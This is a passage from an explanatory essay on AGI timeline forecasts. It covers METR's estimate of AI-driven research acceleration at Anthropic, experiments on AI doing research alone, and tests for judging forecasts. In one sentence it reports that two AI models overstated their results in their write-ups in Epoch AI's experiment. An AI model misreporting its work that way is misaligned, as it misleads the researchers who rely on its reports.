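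Both of the later intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect, so the numbers alone don't establish that it helped. METR still thinks it probably did, and by more than the table shows.

Its reason, given in a progress report (METR 2026), is that the most enthusiastic AI users dropped out of the comparison, some by declining to take part and others by holding back tasks. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 25%. If the programmer won't risk having to do the first five without AI and submits only the others, the experiment will measure no saving.

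METR now considers the method unreliable. Fewer people will agree to work without AI tools as the tools improve, so the experiment fails when its results would matter most. It also measures only how fast individuals write code, which is one part of AI research. A trial could find no gain for open-source programmers even if a company that had reorganised its work around AI was moving much faster.

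### Experiments in which AI does the research

Other researchers have tested whether AI can do research without a person directing it. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI had two models try to invent a training method as good as a recent human-developed one they had never seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

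If the human method had cut a model's error rate from 20% to 10%, for example, a method with 15% of that gain would have cut it to 18.5%. Both models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully match the human method. They had already been exposed to that method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether AI can invent one.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested AI agents on work closer to ordinary research. It gave them two research questions whose answers nobody had published, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers from the original projects rejected both results.

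One training method and two research questions are far too few to estimate how often AI can do research alone. Still, the agents in both studies could write code and run experiments but failed to find a good idea or produce a result that an expert would accept.

This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting people rather than contributing on its own. A company can move twice as fast with AI that does most of the engineering while people choose the questions and reject bad answers. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role, and Anthropic's newest internal models finished training after Kirgis and colleagues had published. The experiments therefore don't contradict METR's estimate, but they are evidence against assuming that AI that doubles a company's speed is close to replacing its researchers.

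### From twofold progress to a date in 2027

Five days after METR published, Lifland and colleagues used its figures to forecast the arrival of a "Superhuman AI Researcher". They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Most of the figures in their argument are not measurements:

| Figure | Where it comes from |
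|---|---|
| 1.9 times faster growth | METR's measurement of scores on the index |
| About 2 times faster progress | METR's judgement, partly from evidence that Anthropic removed |
| 80% of the acceleration due to AI | METR's guess |
| 1.7 times faster progress due to AI | The forecasters' estimate from METR's figures |
| A Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | The forecasters' extrapolation |

A simple calculation roughly reproduces the figure of 1.7. Growth that is 1.9 times as fast is a gain of 0.9 over the old speed, and AI's 80% share of that gain is 0.72, which makes 1.72. If AI had caused only half of the acceleration, the result would be 1.45. It would be 1.32 if AI's share were still 80% but the acceleration were 1.4, the estimate that includes other companies' models.

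Lifland and colleagues stress that making a whole research programme 1.7 times as fast takes much more than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, because computing power and the time experiments take also limit progress. They put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure.

The result surprised them. Less than three months earlier, they had used their model to forecast the same quantity. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive, it gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. The forecast was low partly because of a change they made in December 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the model introduced that month put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their earlier model had, in significant part because they had come to expect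 smaller gains from AI before that point. METR's estimate suggests that this correction went too far.

They then used several methods to get new dates:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI raises their output | Mid-2028 |
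| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing gain in research speed from each point on the index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson in which AI improves its own software ever faster | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their existing model that match an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 | February 2027 |

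Taking everything into account, all of the forecasters concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

As in August, the agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it seems. Several start from information that Anthropic supplied, and the second extends the kind of self-report that METR considers very weak evidence. Each forecast also depends on how good AI must be before a company could do without people, which nobody has measured. However, most of the simpler methods don't account for AI speeding up its own improvement further, and if that happens, their dates could be too late.

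The last method gives the earliest date and depends most on METR's number being right. The forecasters ran the model many times with different inputs and kept the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Such runs were rare before the METR study, so the new date comes from the model's most extreme runs. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, which implies a slower rise, the date moved later.

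The low starting probability should have made the forecasters cautious about the new number as well as the old model. A 4% chance of an acceleration of at least 1.7 means odds of 1 to 24, so reaching even odds would take evidence 24 times as likely if the acceleration is that large as if it is smaller. METR's estimate is hardly that strong, since METR said it would not be surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3. The alternative is that the model's probability was too low. That may well be the correct explanation, and the forecasters have begun looking for the mistake, but a model with a serious mistake is a poor basis for a date as precise as February 2027.

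A forecaster can use METR's estimate with fewer assumptions. Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone expected AI to need ten more years, until 2036, to reach some level at the old speed. At twice that speed it would take five years, until 2031. At 1.3 times the old speed it would take nearly eight years, until 2034, and at three times the old speed just over three years, until 2030.

These changes are large, but they don't by themselves lead to a forecast of 2027. The forecaster must also believe that AI has only a short distance left to cover or that progress will keep accelerating, and METR measured neither. It saw no evidence that a shortage of computing, data or new ideas would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about these limits several times during the study and was not confident. It also had no measurement of how much each improvement in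 AI helps produce the next one, which an intelligence explosion depends on.

### How others read the evidence

Mowshowitz thought the METR study confirmed what AI companies had been saying for months. He calculated that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away, but acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or progress could meet obstacles. He was more struck by how many well-informed people were surprised by the study. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

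Greenblatt's range is a useful check on how much has changed. If the estimate of 1.4 that includes other companies' models is right, and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, the result is 1.32, almost exactly the top of what he expected, and the study would be a modest surprise. If 1.7 is right, the gain over the old speed from AI was more than twice as large as he thought likely. The evidence needed to tell which estimate is right is what Anthropic removed.

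Benjamin Todd, who had found that most forecasters underestimated recent progress, extrapolated from Anthropic's automation figures instead. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, he projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that the research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. His calculation is nearly the same as one of the methods Lifland and colleagues used, so it doesn't independently support their date.

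In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also moved his estimates earlier, mainly for a different reason. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he described how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics and argued that AI research would follow. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

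Patel's change of mind is more interesting than another extrapolation from Anthropic's data because mathematics is independent evidence. But AI research depends on experiments in a way that mathematics doesn't. In Epoch AI's test, the models had thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to learn from and still achieved little of the improvement that the human method did.

Ege Erdil, who has long doubted that test scores are a good guide to AGI, was still much less convinced. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Lifland and colleagues give at least a 35% chance that a similar level of AI will arrive before 2028. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

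Erdil can accept that Anthropic is moving twice as fast and still expect a long wait if he thinks a lot of progress is still needed or the speedup will fade. So the next measurement of Anthropic's speed may not settle his disagreement with the AI Futures Project. A test in which AI agents choose their own research questions and produce results that experts accept would come closer to settling it, because a Superhuman AI Researcher would have to pass that test.

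## What to ask for before accepting a timeline

Most people who see a date for AGI can't reconstruct the forecast behind it, but they can ask how the forecaster got the date and what would show it to be wrong. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala proposed several tools for judging AI predictions, and later disputes suggest others. Together these give nine tests of how well a forecaster has supported a date, though not of whether the date is right.

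### A milestone that outsiders can recognise

An outsider should be able to tell whether the predicted event has happened, because otherwise the forecaster can decide afterwards what counts. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that can "further progress on deep learning and alignment" by March 2028. People could disagree for years about whether a model meets that description, and a generous judge could say that current models already do.

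Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was also imprecise. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Ryan Greenblatt wrote a version precise enough to test and gave that version about a 6% chance of coming true. He gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wanted more precise wording and predictions about what would happen along the way.

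Armstrong and Sotala recommend rewriting even philosophical arguments this way. J. R. Lucas's claim that no machine can equal a human mind is hard to test, but programmers could test a weaker claim drawn from it, that self-reference will cause problems for advanced AI. The weaker claim is also more likely to be true, because it rules out fewer futures.

They warn against using the method to help a favourite argument or damage a disliked one. For example, a sceptic could turn "AGI by 2030" into "a robot that can do any household chore by 2030", which would be easy to test but may not be what the forecaster meant.

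### The steps from inputs to date

A forecaster should show every step between the inputs and the date, so readers can check each one for mistakes. They should also say which inputs are measurements and which are guesses. METR did this when it called its 80% figure for AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration a guess, but Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the figure from the public version.

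Some assumptions never appear in the list of inputs. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", which is progress that enough work and money will produce, from "insight", which needs an unexpected idea. People predict grind fairly well. For example, release dates for video games are often too early but rarely absurd. A forecaster who argues that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed is assuming that AI is grind, so the argument works only if the forecaster can show that AI requires no new idea. Cotra's report is open to this objection because it represents future ideas as a steady improvement in algorithms.

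Armstrong and Sotala's example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. They asked how anyone could estimate when it would be proved, and thought its age hinted that a proof wasn't close. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reports that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge have now proved it, and that Anthropic used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof supports their view that it is hard to predict when an insight will come. But it also suggests that computing power can now produce some insights, which would make the distinction between grind and insight less sharp than it was in 2012.

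A reader can test a forecast that extends a pattern without explaining it by imagining a slightly different history, in which only things the model leaves out have changed, and asking whether the pattern would have survived. Robin Hanson, for instance, has used the timing of earlier revolutions, including farming and industry, to predict the next one. If Europe had had little coal, industry might have come much later, which would have changed the pattern. Anyone who accepts the model must therefore believe that coal mattered little, or that the pattern is partly luck.

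Moore's law does better on this test. Armstrong and colleagues found it hard to imagine a modern technological civilisation where it would fail, except perhaps one without free markets. They meant the test to expose disagreements rather than refute models.

The same test is useful for METR's time horizons. If researchers had developed reasoning models two years later, the horizons would probably have grown more slowly in 2025. Someone who extends the trend therefore assumes that new methods will keep arriving about as often as they have recently.

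A sensitivity analysis shows which inputs affect a forecast enough to be worth arguing about. The coding date in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) depended heavily on how much the AI Futures Project expected AI to speed up research, so readers could have known that a measurement like METR's might move it a lot. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that varying the inputs tests a model's robustness, not its accuracy. For example, a model that predicts space travel based on the length of ships could be very robust but useless as a forecast.

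### Checks before the main date

A hindcast runs a method on past data to see whether it would have predicted what came next. This matters because a flexible curve can fit almost any past data. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in AI progress, it fitted several curves to some of the data and compared how well each predicted the data left out of the fit.

Lifland and Kokotajlo write in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) that they hadn't checked the AI 2027 model against past time horizons before publishing it. After they fixed a bug, the accelerating curve fitted them much better and the steady curve fitted them worse. They admitted that the accelerating curve's good fit was luck.

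A forecaster should also make predictions that could prove wrong long before the main date. Readers can then learn something about the model without waiting for AGI, and the forecaster has less room to explain away a miss.

Somebody other than the forecaster should score those predictions. In 2021 Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year forecast of AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that Kokotajlo "got it all right" and then lists exceptions. Two events came earlier than he forecast. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. The rise in AI-generated propaganda he expected didn't happen. The record is still impressive for a forecast written before ChatGPT, but Alexander wasn't an independent judge because he was working on *AI 2027* himself.

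Forecasters can make scoring easier by stating their errors as numbers. For example, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raises its author's estimate of AI's time horizon on easy-to-check software tasks from about 4 times the horizon on METR's tasks to around 20 times. Partly because of this, the author went from expecting slower progress in 2026 than in 2025 to expecting faster progress.

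### What a near-term miss can teach

Suppose two models both give 2035 as the median date for AGI. The first gave a 4% chance that by now AI would be making a leading company's progress at least 1.7 times as fast, and the second gave 40%. If that has happened, the result favours the second model by ten to one. A reader who had trusted them equally should now give the second a 91% chance of being the better model. A reader who had trusted the first five times as much should now favour the second by two to one.

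If AI had sped up progress by less than that, the first model would have gained credibility, but only by a ratio of 96 to 60, or 1.6 to one. A model that gives an event a very low probability loses much credibility if the event happens and gains little if it doesn't.

The rival model is invented, but the 4% is not. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, notes that Kokotajlo had given about that probability to the acceleration that METR's study suggests. The study isn't a certain observation, though. Suppose METR's findings are three times as likely if the true figure is at least 1.7 as they are if it is lower. The support from each model is then:

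- first model: 0.04 × 3 + 0.96 × 1 = 1.08
- second model: 0.40 × 3 + 0.60 × 1 = 1.80

The findings now favour the second model by only five to three, much less than they first seemed to, because nobody can be sure that the surprising event happened.

### Evidence and interests

Other people should be able to inspect the evidence, because even an honest forecaster can misread it. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic of an intelligence explosion thought METR's public report was "missing too much". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

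Secrecy also makes the critics' claims harder to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses little or no data from Anthropic in its case against the forecasts, because Anthropic hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

Readers should also know what a forecaster or a supplier of data stands to gain. A company selling shares may benefit from seeming to move fast, and a group that wants a slowdown may benefit from alarm. Mother Jones reports that critics question how well METR can act as a check on Anthropic while relying on the company's cooperation. Alexander's introduction to *AI 2027* discloses that one of the team worked at an investment firm that was an early investor in Anthropic.

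A forecaster's stake in a timeline is a reason to check the number more carefully, but it doesn't make the number wrong. Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that a non-expert's prediction came from someone else, such as the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Unabomber. A reader whose opinion of the prediction then changes is judging the author instead of the argument.

### Four estimates compared

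The table applies the tests to Good's 1962 estimate of 1978, Cotra's 2020 report, the April 2025 model behind *AI 2027*, and the November 2026 forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

| Test | Good, 1962 | Cotra, 2020 | AI 2027 model | November 2026 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisable milestone | Partly: an explosion in science, with no threshold | Partly: economic growth, but only if people used the software widely | Partly: exact, but first visible inside a company | Weak: depends on what a company would prefer |
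| Path from inputs to date | No | Yes | Mostly: code published, but one curve in the write-up went unused | Partly: methods shown, final date a judgement |
| Measured inputs, marked guesses | No measured rate of progress, but doubts admitted | Mixed, with many guesses marked | Mixed, with some guesses easy to mistake for results | Mixed: the 1.9 measured, the 80% guessed |
| Sensitivity analysis | No | Partly: several anchors, but a fixed rate for algorithms | Partly: ranges for most inputs, but not for the 10% shortening | Partly: several methods compared |
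| Hindcast | No | Partly: low anchors checked against existing AI | Not before publication | Weak: one method keeps only runs that fit the new figure |
| Near-term predictions | No | Yes: spending and efficiency | Yes: time horizons | The main date itself falls due by the end of 2027 |
| Scored record | None yet | None yet; others have since scored her inputs | Partly: Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast | Mixed: the August model gave the new result under 4% |
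| Evidence open to inspection | Little to inspect | Yes | Yes | No: Anthropic removed much of it |
| Interests | None apparent | Clear: she worked for a funder of AI safety | Disclosed, including the link to Anthropic | Authors openly want a slowdown; the data came from a company about to sell shares |

Good's estimate does worst, and Armstrong and Sotala cite it as one that rests simply on the predictor's feelings. Cotra's does best, even though her date now looks too late because of a bad input. She showed that input clearly, which let other people find and replace it.

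The November update is harder to judge. It starts from an estimate of how much AI speeds up research, which is much more directly related to the milestone than the number of synapses in a brain, but readers can inspect less of its evidence than of Cotra's. Lifland and colleagues published it quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

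### Whether the tests ask too much

None of the four forecasts passes every test, so a reader who requires that will have to reject them all. Perhaps no forecast of a new technology could, because an invention that doesn't exist yet has no success rate to measure, and its developers may have good reasons for secrecy.

The tests can also favour the wrong forecaster. Armstrong and colleagues judged that the planners of the 1956 Dartmouth conference should, by all reasonable measures, have been more reliable than Hubert Dreyfus, but his predictions turned out better.

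Forecasters may also choose whatever is easiest to measure. A model based only on computing power can have excellent data, a clear formula and a good match with past progress, yet leave out a research breakthrough that is still needed. Looking for hidden assumptions therefore matters more than counting the tests a forecast passes. If a forecast fails a test, that is usually a reason to widen its range of dates rather than shift it earlier or later.

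### A flawed model or none

Lifland and Kokotajlo argue that imperfect models are worth publishing because people have to make decisions anyway. They think "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". They compare their work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can leave armies less surprised by a war even though they can't predict one.

Lifland's example is someone deciding whether to go to law school, which is expensive at first and pays off over a career. Lifland would like the student to estimate the chance, say 10%, that AGI will arrive before graduation, and then ask whether the degree is still worth it. A student who instead ignores AGI because it is speculative is acting as if it were far away, and one who avoids all expensive commitments because the future is uncertain is acting as if it could be close.

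Armstrong and colleagues provide some support, citing research in which experts often did worse than simple formulas built from the experts' own criteria. But showing that a formula is more accurate requires knowing the right answers, and nobody yet knows when AGI will arrive.

Critics reply that a bad formal model can do more harm than an admitted guess, because people trust it more. In the 2010s, politicians in Europe defended spending cuts with an economics paper on government debt and growth. Its spreadsheet was later found to omit several countries from an average by mistake. A minister who cited only a feeling that debt was dangerous would have had a weaker argument, and opponents would have known how weak it was.

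The AI 2027 model supports both sides. Correcting the problems that titotal and another critic found, along with a few smaller ones, moved one of its medians from August 2027 to November 2029. Its estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. Outsiders could find the problems only because the team published the model and offered to pay for corrections. But almost a million people visited the project's website within weeks of its release, and presumably few of them checked the code.

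A flawed model is better than none for people who can examine it and change the inputs. For people who will see only the date, a plain guess may be safer, since it doesn't suggest more knowledge than the forecaster has. Forecasters who publish a model can help both groups by putting the model's biggest guess next to the headline date, not in an appendix.

### Plans for more than one date

Titotal recommended plans that work under extreme uncertainty and don't backfire badly if a forecast is wrong. Lifland generally agreed but asked what extreme uncertainty means. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance of it arriving in the next ten would be only 1%, and almost nobody would need to prepare. Someone who gives even a little weight to the dates AI companies suggest would act very differently.

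Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He rejects any plan that needs more time than that, and any plan that assumes 2027 and has no fallback if progress takes longer.

An invented example shows how much such a plan can reduce the need for an exact date. A government can prepare for AGI within five years, prepare for AGI in about thirty, or divide its effort. Its advisers score each choice out of ten:

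| Plan | If AGI comes early | If AGI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare only for an early date | 10 | 2 |
| Prepare only for a late date | 0 | 10 |
| Divide the effort | 6 | 7 |

If p is the chance of an early date, the average scores are 2 + 8p, 10 − 10p and 7 − p. Dividing the effort is best when p is between 33% and 56%, so two advisers who put the chance at 35% and 55% can agree to divide it.

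But a good compromise doesn't always exist. Someone who wants to influence AI policy might join the current government at once if AGI is near, or spend ten years becoming an expert if it is far off. Doing a little of each could fail in both cases. If the divided plan scored only 4 either way, it would never be the best choice, and the decision would depend on whether the chance of an early date was above or below 44%. A rough timeline would be enough for an adviser who put that chance at 10% or 80%, but not for one who put it at 40%.
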